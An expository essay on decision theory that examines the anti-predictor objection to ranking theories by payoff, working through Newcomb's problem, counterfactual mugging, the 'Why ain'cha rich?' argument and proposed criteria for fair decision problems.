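# Anti-predictor objections in decision theory and the need for a prior over environments

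## Predictors, anti-predictors and the objection

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, philosophers often compare theories by imagining a being that predicts what people will do and pays them accordingly, then asking which theory's followers end up richest. The anti-predictor objection is that for any theory, one can also imagine a being that pays that theory's followers badly. If so, philosophers cannot rank the theories by their payoffs in one imagined case until they settle how much each possible case should count.

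Writers in the debate call such a being a predictor and often name it Omega. An anti-predictor is a predictor that punishes the choice, policy or theory that another predictor rewards.

### Theories, environments and priors

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among options, given an agent's beliefs and preferences. The environment is everything outside the agent that determines what each choice earns, including any predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a simple model, taken from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. A policy is a complete plan for what the agent does in each situation it might meet. For example, "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, and otherwise leave it" is a policy, while "take an umbrella" is an act. A prior is a set of probabilities that the agent holds before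 a given piece of evidence comes in, and a prior over environments assigns such probabilities to the environments the agent might be in.

Four decision theories matter here, and all of them are versions of expected utility maximisation. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest sum. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the sum in roughly this form:

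EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. The theories differ on how the agent should construct that hypothetical case, and one of them replaces acts with policies.

- Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The agent holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, including any prediction that someone has already made.
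- Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that, taken as evidence, goes with the highest expected utility. The agent asks how good it would be to learn that she had done it, and it makes no difference why the act and the outcome go together.
- Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent choose as if settling the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In her reasoning a competent prediction of her choice varies with the choice, while a merely statistical correlation does not.
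- Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai (2009) first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, has the agent choose the policy that is best by a prior held before her observations, and then follow it. Her observations determine which part of the plan she carries out, but they do not change the probabilities by which she judged the plan.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill distinguishes CDT, EDT and FDT by which correlations they count. A CDT agent counts only causal correlations, an EDT agent counts all correlations, and an FDT agent counts only those that run through her own algorithm. He doubts that this last category is well defined, because nobody has given a satisfactory account of what would follow if a fixed piece of mathematics had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list this as an open problem. It matters little in what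 follows, so long as the predictor works by modelling the agent's reasoning.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and it is still the standard test case. An agent faces a transparent box A with $1,000 in it and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a 99% accuracy record has already put the million in box B if it predicted that she would take only box B, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

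A CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor has already made its prediction, so taking box A as well leaves her $1,000 better off, whatever the probability that box B is full.

An EDT agent one-boxes. Given that she one-boxes, the million is there with 99% probability, so she expects $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The exception is an EDT agent who is already certain that she will two-box, and does so because she cannot condition on one-boxing. An FDT agent calculates the same two figures, but the link between act and prediction matters to her because the predictor has modelled her decision procedure. A UDT agent also one-boxes, because she observes no evidence about the contents before choosing and predictors reward the policy of one-boxing.

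So one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in favour of theories that recommend one-boxing.

### Counterfactual mugging

EDT and UDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about a case from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, which the agent knows to be honest and a reliable predictor, tells her that it tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and asks her for $100. It also tells her that if the coin had come up heads, it would have paid her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails.

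Nesov rules out easy solutions by stipulating that the agent will never meet Omega again and that paying will change nothing else in the world. She also learns of the game only after the toss, too late to sign a contract that would have made refusing more expensive than paying.

After the toss, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

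CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, according to a summary of the problem on the forum LessWrong. The CDT agent refuses because paying has no good effects, and the EDT agent refuses because, once she knows that the coin landed tails, paying is evidence only that she will be $100 poorer. A UDT agent pays, because she acts on the policy that was best by the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of FDT implies that an FDT agent also pays, because she does not condition on having seen tails and she treats Omega's prediction as depending on what her procedure would output if asked. According to the same summary, people generally agree that an agent who can commit to paying beforehand should do so, and the dispute is over an agent who never had the chance to commit.

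This case already depends on a prior. The agent gains from paying only in a branch that she knows did not happen, and that branch counts only because she gives heads the weight it had before the toss. With a biased coin, paying would remain the better policy as long as the prior probability of heads was above 1 in 101. Nobody disputes the prior for heads, because the coin is stipulated to be fair. The story gives less guidance on which beings, other than this Omega, the agent should have allowed for before she met it.

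### The objection in steps

The objection generalises from that gap.

1. People rank decision theories by what their followers earn in test cases.
2. For every decision theory there is some possible environment that punishes it, in the sense that its followers earn less there than the followers of some rival.
3. Nothing in the test cases fixes which environments count, or for how much.
4. So a ranking of decision theories by payoff needs weights on environments, which is to say a prior.

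An early version of the objection appears in the comments under Nesov's post. One commenter pointed out that a superintelligence rewarding people predicted to act one way could exist just as easily as one rewarding people predicted to do the opposite, and that the most rational precommitment depends on which of them one expects to meet.

The first premise describes a practice that not everyone follows. Yudkowsky and Soares follow it openly. They would rather judge a theory by how much utility its followers tend to achieve than by whether it respects some principle of choice. MacAskill is sympathetic to the spirit of that standard but finds it underspecified. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that the standard theories also rest on general arguments, in particular theorems that derive expected utility maximisation from constraints on rational preference. The objection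 has little force against someone who accepts CDT on grounds like these, and applies mainly to people who argue for a theory from the money its followers make.

The second premise is hard to deny. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no decision theory outperforms all others in every setting, writing that "dominance of that form is impossible". Dominance would have made weights unnecessary, because a theory whose followers did at least as well as everyone else in every environment, and better in some, would rank first under any prior.

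The rankings of decision theories change from case to case even without a hostile predictor. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, while an EDT agent, on the usual reading, refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The EDT agent gives up $1,000 without reducing its risk of cancer, so CDT does better than EDT here, though it does worse in Newcomb's problem. This is only weak evidence against EDT, since some refined versions of the theory recommend smoking, and Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon the case as badly confused.

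Most of the controversy is about the third premise. One response is to argue that some environments do not count because they are not fair tests of a decision theory. Another is to accept the conclusion and look for a defensible set of weights. The objection does not imply that all decision theories, or all weightings, are equally good. Schwarz gives the example of an engineer who wants to build an agent that will collect as much utility as possible over its lifetime. She can sensibly ask which decision rule to install, but she cannot answer without knowing something about the agent's environment.

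### Three kinds of anti-predictor

The second premise covers predictors that work in quite different ways, and a reply that disposes of one may leave another standing.

Some anti-predictors penalize agents simply for following a particular decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to an agent if and only if the agent follows EDT. Schwarz imagines someone who offers FDT agents a choice between bad and worse options, while CDT agents get splendid ones. The penalty doesn't depend on what the agents do, so two agents who would act alike in every situation could leave with very different sums. Such cases are easy to invent but seem the least instructive. Yudkowsky and Soares say that we learn little about whether a theory is good for making decisions from its poor results in a case designed to punish its users, which seems right.

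A subtler anti-predictor computes what a fixed theory recommends and punishes that act, whoever performs it. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a recipe for building one against any theory, which he calls XDT. There is a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and the agent may take only one of them. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise it contains $2,000. The agent knows all this. Suppose XDT recommends the transparent box. Then the opaque box holds $2,000, and XDT's followers leave with $1,000 when they could have had twice as much. Suppose instead that XDT recommends the opaque box. Then it is empty, and they leave with nothing while the other box holds $1,000. Either way, an agent whose theory simply inverts XDT's recommendation in this problem does $1,000 better. (If XDT permits either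 box, the opaque box is empty and XDT's followers are free to take it.)

Unlike punishment by name, this setup does not require whoever sets up the boxes to know which theory the agent follows. An XDT agent and her rival face the same boxes with the same contents, and each is paid for the box she takes. Someone must be able to work out what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to use XDT, but nobody has to predict what a particular person will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar game in a footnote, in which somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original FDT agent always loses this game, while CDT and EDT agents might win it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the game as intuitively unfair to the FDT agent but admit that it is unclear how to turn that intuition into a general principle.

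Other anti-predictors pay according to what the agent would do in a different situation. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, the mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, though there are no boxes and the agent has no choice to make. The best-known example is No-mega, which pays people who would refuse Omega in counterfactual mugging. Defenders of counterfactual mugging cannot easily dismiss these anti-predictors for rewarding what an agent would do elsewhere, because on heads Omega also pays the agent for what she would have done on tails.

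### When a prior matters

It is tempting to conclude that every predictor has a mirror image and that the two cancel out. That is too quick. Take Newcomb's problem and reverse the predictor's rule, so that it puts the million in box B only for people it expects to take both boxes. When the prediction is correct, the payoffs are these:

| | Standard predictor | Reversed predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
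| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose the agent knows that she is facing the reversed predictor. If she follows CDT, she takes both boxes, for the same reason as before. An EDT, FDT or UDT agent now takes both boxes too, because at 99% accuracy two-boxing has an expected value of $991,000 and one-boxing an expected value of $10,000. All of these agents get $1,001,000 when the predictor is right. The reversed predictor punishes one-boxing, but EDT, FDT and UDT agents avoid the penalty because they know the rule has changed. They still do better than CDT agents against the standard predictor and tie with them against the reversed one, so no prior over the two predictors could put CDT agents ahead.

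Now suppose the agent cannot tell which predictor she is facing. Let q be her probability that it is the standard one, and assume for simplicity that both predictors are infallible. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q, so one-boxing is better only if q is above 50.05%. A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever the value of q. An EDT or FDT agent needs a value for q before she can act, and no description of the two predictors, however detailed, provides one.

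A prior also matters when one choice affects payoffs in several environments at once, even if the agent always knows which of them she is in. Suppose that an agent will meet either the standard Newcomb predictor, with probability w, or a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent facing the boxes knows she has met the predictor, and she one-boxes. She averages $1,000,000 × w over the two possibilities, because the mind reader gives her nothing. A CDT agent two-boxes, so she gets $1,000 from the predictor but $1,000,000 from the mind reader. If w is 90%, the EDT agent averages $900,000 and the CDT agent $100,900; if w is 10%, the averages are $100,000 and $900,100. The EDT agent has the higher average when w exceeds a threshold just above one half.

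A UDT agent would take the mind reader into account from the start and choose the policy with the higher average payoff under her prior. She therefore does as well as the better of the other two when her prior is close to the true odds, but only as well as the worse when it puts w on the wrong side of the threshold.

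## The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument and rewards for irrational dispositions

The best-known argument that uses payoffs to support a decision theory is a taunt. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem think they choose rationally, and one-boxers reply, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" According to Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis recorded the taunt in 1981. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, looked for a case in which two-boxers could return the taunt and regretfully concluded that there was none, though later philosophers have proposed several.

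### From richer to more rational

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out the argument in a form that he takes from Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*. It runs roughly like this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, the average return to one-boxing is higher than the average return to two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
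4. So CDT recommends the foreseeably worse option to anyone who faces the problem.

Defenders of EDT conclude that it is rational to one-box. Nobody disputes the averages, which are $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers when the predictor is 99% accurate. The problem is that "one-boxing does better" in the third step is ambiguous. It can mean that people who one-box end up with more money, which follows from the averages. It can also mean that a person standing in front of the boxes would get more by taking only one, which CDT's defenders deny.

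Some people argue instead from expected return, the average payoff of an option given that the agent chooses it. If a choice is rational exactly when it has the highest expected return, then one-boxing is rational. Wells objects that this premise is EDT itself, so a defender of CDT has no reason to grant it. He prefers to read the argument as an inference to the best explanation. EDT's followers end up richer than CDT's in Newcomb's problem, and the best explanation is supposedly that EDT gives better advice. On this reading, the argument fails if something else explains the gap better.

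### The reply that the predictor rigged the game

CDT's defenders have another explanation, which Wells credits to Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978). Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it. In Lewis's terms, the predictor richly pre-rewards the irrational choice. One-boxers find a million dollars in box B because the predictor expected them to choose irrationally, and they would have left with $1,000 more if they had taken both boxes.

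Wells illustrates the reply with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts the million in box B only for people it judges to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only box B every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue becomes far richer despite forgoing $1,000 a month, and Green could not have done better. EDT also recommends taking both boxes here, since an agent who knows her eye colour learns nothing about it from her choice. To apply the point to Newcomb's problem, Wells supposes that the predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with that property would get a chance at a million dollars far more often than people without it, which would explain the gap in wealth.

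A CDT agent treats the property and the eye colour alike, because she cannot now change either. An FDT agent would do the same only if the scan detected a correlate of one-boxing and did not model her decision procedure.

Joyce explained the reply in terms of options, in a passage from his 1999 book that Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel says the psychologist making the predictions knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. She can admit that she would have been better off as the type who refuses. But when she wishes she were like Irene, she is wishing for Irene's options, and she can still think Irene made the wrong choice among them.

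Schwarz reports in *Why ain'cha rich?* that Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, agrees that two-boxing is best given the situation the agent is in when she chooses. Ahmed thinks this is beside the point, because people who pay attention to such facts consistently do worse. Schwarz replies that practical rationality is about making the best of one's actual situation. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed also argues that many philosophers cannot consistently reply that two-boxers had no opportunity to win the million, because of what they say about Frankfurt cases. In such a case, a person does something of his own accord while a bystander stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Ahmed's argument applies only to philosophers who say that this person had no opportunity to do otherwise.

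EDT's defenders need a similar reply when the boxes are transparent. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* retells an argument of Gibbard and Harper's as a conversation between two game-show contestants, Erica the one-boxer and Chloe the two-boxer. In an earlier round, both could see that the predictor had left their left-hand box empty. A third contestant, Fred, saw a million dollars in his, took only that box, and passed up another $1,000. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, although he ended up richer than she did. She says that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence. Chloe says that she and Erica faced different choices in the final round because there was more money in front of Erica. Erica and Chloe each use their own account of what makes two choices the same to explain why ending up poorer doesn't show that they chose badly.

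### A disposition worth having and an act worth doing

Rachel can wish to be the refusing type and still take the money because a disposition may be worth having even when the act it leads to is not worth doing. The benefits of a disposition include how other people treat someone who has it. A CDT agent judges an act only by what it would cause in the situation she is already in.

Rational people can do worse than irrational ones even in ordinary cases. Schwarz describes Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who is thinking of blackmailing him. If Donald refuses to pay, he exposes her as a blackmailer, but his secret comes out too. Paying hurts him less, and because Stormy knows this, she blackmails him. If she knew that he would expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. So Donald would be better off if people knew him to be irrational.

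This lets CDT's defenders accept much of what one-boxers say. Everyone agrees that an agent who can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her should do so, because this causes the million to be in the box. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, compares this to turning one's future self into an automaton, which takes only box B when the boxes arrive but makes no decision. His claim that nobody can rationally decide to one-box applies to agents who still have a decision to make.

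Yudkowsky rejects any standard of rationality whose followers predictably lose. His slogan is "Rational agents should WIN", and he recommends looking at which agents leave with the most money before asking which choices are reasonable. He grants that a being might reward people for having a certain gene. It might also reward people for using a particular algorithm, such as choosing the last option in English alphabetical order, and pay nothing to someone who picks the same option for another reason. But Omega pays anyone it expects to take only box B, whatever their reasoning, so he rejects the charge that Omega favours the irrational. He concludes that a rational agent never envies someone merely for their choice. Since Rachel envies Irene only for what she chose, he argues, Rachel should choose it too.

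This principle seems to me less decisive than it sounds.

If Rachel could swap only her act for Irene's, with the boxes as they are, she would lose $1,000. She envies Irene's act together with the prediction that preceded it. Yudkowsky treats the two as a package because the prediction tracks the choice, while CDT's defenders separate them because the choice does not cause the prediction. The principle therefore supports one-boxing only for people who already agree with Yudkowsky that the two belong together. He says he has not given a knockdown criticism of CDT.

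It is also unclear whether one-boxing is the better disposition. Schwarz tests this with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it worked out that she would two-box in the original Newcomb's problem, and nothing if it worked out that she would one-box there. Everyone, including FDT agents, should take both boxes in this case. Agents disposed to one-box in the original problem then get $1,000, while those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000.

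Like Omega, this demon pays agents according to their predicted choices, regardless of the reasoning behind them, although the choices are from a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to call Newcomb's Revenge less fair or more far-fetched than the original. He says we cannot tell which disposition would serve an agent better without more information about the world.

### Cases where EDT's followers end up poorer

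In Newcomb's Revenge, one-boxers do worse because of what they would choose in a different problem. Several philosophers have looked for cases where EDT's followers do worse because of what they choose in the case itself.

Frank Arntzenius proposed one in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, the agent must place one of two bets:

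| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before a bettor chooses a team, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose. If she follows EDT and hears that she will win, she bets on the Red Sox, because she would win $2 on them and only $1 on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she again bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore backs the weaker team every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius argued that a CDT agent learns nothing about the game from the predictor's message, bets on the Yankees every time, and gains an average of 70 cents.

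Ahmed and Price raised two objections. The first, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when a person can coherently believe in backward causation, is that the example is subtly incoherent. The second is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells's discussion of the example illustrates the second objection. Among people told that they will win, Red Sox bettors get $2 and Yankees bettors get $1. Among people told that they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and Yankees bettors lose $2. EDT's followers do better in both groups, but they do worse overall because 90% of them are told that they will lose, while 90% of CDT's followers are told that they will win.

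This is the rigged-game reply with the sides exchanged: EDT's defenders now say that their opponents had better prospects when they chose. CDT's defenders could answer that their news was good because they were going to back the stronger team, much as one-boxers say about the million. Schwarz complains that judging people by the returns they could expect given their information, using ordinary conditional probabilities, already means judging them by EDT.

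Wells explains another weakness in the example. Arntzenius assumed that the CDT agent has no beliefs about which bet she will place. Suppose instead that she expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose. She should infer that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. But if she then expects to bet on the Red Sox, the Yankees look better. A CDT agent who understands how she makes decisions therefore cannot count on always betting on the Yankees and earning the 70 cents.

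Wells's own case, Newcomb Coin Toss, avoids that instability. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, and she can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. So far there is no reason to pay. People who take it for free gain an average of $1,000, and people who pay lose an average of $2,000. Wells then adds a predictor, which comes along after the coin toss, predicts whether the agent will pay for the box, and sets a light accordingly:

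| | Predicts that she takes it for free | Predicts that she pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | Light on | Predictor tosses a coin |
| Box contains the invoice | Predictor tosses a coin | Light off |

The agent can look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay a fee of $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor foresaw it, and the light is on only because the box holds the cheque, so she is sure to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of the cheque is two in three, and she expects to gain about $2,667. So she pays. If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it certainly holds the invoice, and she loses $4,000. If she pays, there is a one in three chance of the cheque, and she expects to lose about $3,667, so she pays again. Before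 looking, she would rather take the box for free, but she can foresee that she will pay for it if she sees the light. She therefore pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whether it is on or off, and gains $1,000 on average.

Wells argues that unequal opportunities cannot explain this gap, because the coin fixes the contents of the box before the predictor acts. One objection is that the EDT agent would do just as well as the CDT agent if she could bind herself in advance to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent cannot bind herself either, and still does better.

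Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. He identifies four decision problems that Wells's example could describe, and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each, though typically with better opportunities. He also offers a case in which the two groups have the same opportunities and CDT's followers do worse.

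As Weatherson summarises Ahmed's complaint, the two agents are in different positions at the first stage because each knows whether she will use EDT or CDT after seeing the light. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a committed two-boxer expects an empty box and a committed one-boxer expects a full one. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT fails as well. That argument was meant to embarrass convinced followers of CDT, who usually know what they are going to do, so a defender of EDT might gain little by replying that two people could arrive at Newcomb's boxes undecided, with the same expectations.

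Weatherson also has a case in which, he argues, the agents do not differ in this way. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon wants to guess correctly and has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would announce on heads and on tails. If she would announce the same thing either way, or if her announcement surprises the demon, it guesses at random. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

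| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone announces Up. On tails, an EDT agent compares what she can expect to earn from each announcement if the demon has foreseen her choice. Up would leave the demon unable to tell how the coin landed and earn her 34 on average. Down would reveal that it landed tails and earn her 44, so she announces Down. Her average over heads and tails is 42.

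The several current versions of CDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about cases like this one. Some of them recommend Down as well. On Gallow's version, the chooser also considers what each announcement would earn if the demon had predicted the other one, and she announces Up. Whichever way the coin lands, the demon then guesses at random, and she averages 127.

Weatherson does not conclude that Gallow's theory is better. He points out that if the 400 were any positive number below 60, the EDT agent would have the higher average, although neither agent's choices would change. The 400 is a payoff on heads, and the agents disagree only about tails. So the ranking depends on a number that neither agent has reason to consider when making the choice they disagree about.

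### Wealth and the creation of wealth

Gallow's dialogue offers CDT's defenders a different response that still connects money to rationality. Chloe first tries to equalise opportunities by asking how each strategy would do over the same long run of games. This fails because a strategy that is predictable in its own long run would have to be unpredictable in someone else's. She ends up judging a choice by the wealth it creates, meaning the difference between what the chooser gets and what the other option would have given them in the same circumstances.

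The predictor in the dialogue is 90% reliable. On average, Chloe can expect to find $101,000 in the two boxes, and she takes all of it. Erica can expect to find $901,000, and she leaves $1,000 of it behind. By Chloe's standard, Erica is like an heir who squanders part of an inheritance. Chloe adds that the predictor could just as well have paid the million into Erica's bank account the day before. In that version, refusing the $1,000 would clearly add nothing to Erica's fortune.

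Under this standard, the rational choice can leave a person poorer, as in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and nothing if it expected her to take X. People who take X average $10, when Y would have given them $20, so they squander $10. People who take Y get $20, when X would have given them an average of $90, so they squander $70. Chloe therefore recommends X and accepts that she will end up with half as much as Erica. Erica finds this silly, but Chloe says that a rational person can end up poor if less money is available to her.

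By then Erica and Chloe agree on the arithmetic. Erica accepts that leaving the $1,000 did not cause the million to be there, but she still wants credit for it because leaving the $1,000 was evidence that it was there. Chloe gives credit only for what a choice causes. This is the original dispute between EDT and CDT, so wealth creation cannot settle it for anyone who has not already taken a side.

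### Who can call the game rigged

Schwarz thinks that arguments of this kind always beg the question when people use them to choose between decision theories. They have force only if the people under comparison faced the same choice, and the defenders of each theory count choices as the same in their own way. Applied to the two versions of Newcomb's problem, the three ways give these results:

| What must match for two choices to be the same | Who does better with an opaque box B | Who does better with both boxes transparent |
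|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent cannot causally affect (CDT) | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| The agent's information when she chooses (EDT) | One-boxers | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| The general set-up, whatever the agent sees in the boxes (FDT) | One-boxers | One-boxers |

In every row, the people who follow the theory in brackets do better. Schwarz accepts the first row but admits that he has no neutral argument for it, and he thinks that Ahmed and the defenders of FDT have none for theirs. He is also unsure how FDT's defenders would fill in the third row for problems in general.

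The rigged-game reply is therefore widely available. CDT's defenders can use it in Newcomb's problem, and EDT's defenders can use it against Fred and Arntzenius. FDT's defenders can say that the demon in Newcomb's Revenge has rigged the game against them. But the reply is not available in Wells's coin toss without the predictor. Someone who pays $3,000 for a box he could have had for free cannot blame his losses on the set-up, because the people who took it for free had the same chance of the cheque, and all three theories agree about that.

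The reply that the predictor rewards irrationality therefore defends two-boxers against the argument. It offers another possible explanation of why one-boxers end up richer, which is enough to block the inference from their wealth to their rationality. But it does not show that two-boxing is rational, because it assumes that. One-boxers are in the same position when they dismiss a case that makes them poorer.

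Each theory looks best by its own standard for a more general reason. An agent who follows any of these theories compares what she would get from each option, but "would get" means something different in each theory. If we use one theory's meaning to judge which choice gets the agent the most utility, we will pick the choice that theory recommends.

The circularity is weaker when people choose a decision rule in advance. A CDT agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, and who can still influence the prediction, has reason by her own standard to make herself a one-boxer. Wells notes that an EDT agent about to face Newcomb Coin Toss would, if she could, make sure she followed CDT's advice. Both agents would abandon their own theory for that problem, but they can do so only because they know which problem is coming.

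## Which decision problems count as fair tests

If a mind reader pays only people who follow CDT, they will end up richer than their rivals, but hardly anyone would take that as a reason to follow CDT. People who rank decision theories by payoffs can therefore answer the anti-predictor objection by excluding some problems. FDT's defenders, who call these problems unfair, need a rule that excludes them but keeps Newcomb's problem. The rule has to specify which facts about an agent may affect her payoff.

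### Three definitions

There are three main candidates, each wider than the last:

- In an act-only problem, the payoff depends on the act that the agent performs and on nothing else about her. An example is a choice between a button that pays $1,000 and a button that pays $10,000.
- In a predicted-act problem, the payoff may also depend on predictions of that same act. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition but not by the act-only one.
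- In a whole-policy problem, the payoff may depend on everything the agent would do, including her choices in situations she never meets. Counterfactual mugging is fair only by this definition, because on heads Omega pays the agent for what she would have done on tails.

All three definitions of fairness let chance affect the payoff, as long as the odds are the same for everyone. They don't let the payoff depend on the agent's reasons, so two agents with the same policy have the same prospects in any fair problem.

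Yudkowsky distinguished act-only problems from predicted-act problems in 2010, while working on a forerunner of FDT. He first called a problem fair if doing worse in it than other agents reflects badly on an agent's rationality. That definition cannot settle a dispute about which agents are rational, so he looked for a test that people could apply to a problem's description. He required that the mechanism producing the payoffs refer to nothing about the agent except the choices she makes in the problem.

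He asked about the mechanism because a record of past results can mislead. In his example, vaccine B would leave people with a certain genotype ill for just one day, but none of them has tried it. Everyone who chose vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who chose B was ill for a month, so the outcome seems to depend only on the choice, even though choosing A is a mistake for people with that genotype.

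Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails Yudkowsky's test because of a footnote, which says the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who takes only box B because of a coin toss then earns less than someone who takes only box B after thinking it over, so Yudkowsky drops the footnote.

He also matched theories to classes of problem. He argued that no agent can outperform a CDT agent in act-only problems, because an agent's payoff there depends on her only through what her act causes. In predicted-act problems a CDT agent can do worse than others, because she ignores that her payoff also depends on her choice through the prediction. An agent who takes predictions into account when working out what each choice earns, and then makes the choice that earns the most, should do at least as well as any other. FDT is meant to produce such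 an agent. UDT is the natural candidate for whole-policy problems. These claims assume that the agent knows how the payoffs work, and even then there are exceptions. In Skalse's boxes, for example, the payoff depends only on the act, but followers of the targeted theory still lose.

By 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares were using a looser, informal definition, on which a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her "behavior in the dilemma at hand". They know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival, but admit they have no formal criterion of fairness. Schwarz, who refereed a draft of their paper, quotes a version that referred to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand".

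The draft's extra words matter for one of its own examples, the mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent and herself $1,000,000 each, unless the agent wires her $1,000. She predicts perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on getting her letter. CDT and EDT agents would pay, so they get the letter. An FDT agent would refuse, so it gets no letter and loses nothing. Its payoff depends on how it would respond to a letter it never receives. The draft's wording covers this case, but Yudkowsky's 2010 rule, read strictly, does not, because it lets the mechanism refer only to decisions that the agent actually faces.

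FDT's defenders therefore cannot limit fair tests to problems where the payoffs depend only on the agent's predicted act, since their preferred version of FDT chooses a policy instead of an act. But they do not want to count every problem where the payoffs depend on the agent's whole policy as fair. So they have to distinguish what an agent would do elsewhere in the same problem from what she would do in a different problem.

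### Sorting the hard cases

The definitions sort the main examples as follows:

| Case | What the payoff depends on, apart from chance | Narrowest class that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | The act | Act-only |
| Newcomb's problem | The act and a prediction of it | Predicted-act |
| Mechanical blackmail | What the agent would do if a letter came | Whole-policy |
| Counterfactual mugging | What the agent does, or would do, on tails | Whole-policy |
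| Mind reader who pays Newcomb two-boxers | What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Whole-policy |
| Newcomb's Revenge | The act, and what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Whole-policy |
| Mind reader who pays CDT agents as such | The agent's theory | None |
| Dick Kick'em | The agent's theory | None |

The last case comes from a forum post, *The Dick Kick’em Paradox*. A mind reader kicks people who believe in one decision theory and leaves alone people who believe in another. The story works with any two theories that sometimes disagree, so it could make either one look worse. *The Dick Kick’em Paradox* concludes that either such comparisons prove nothing or the idea of mind-reading agents is flawed, and that Newcomb's problem is no better.

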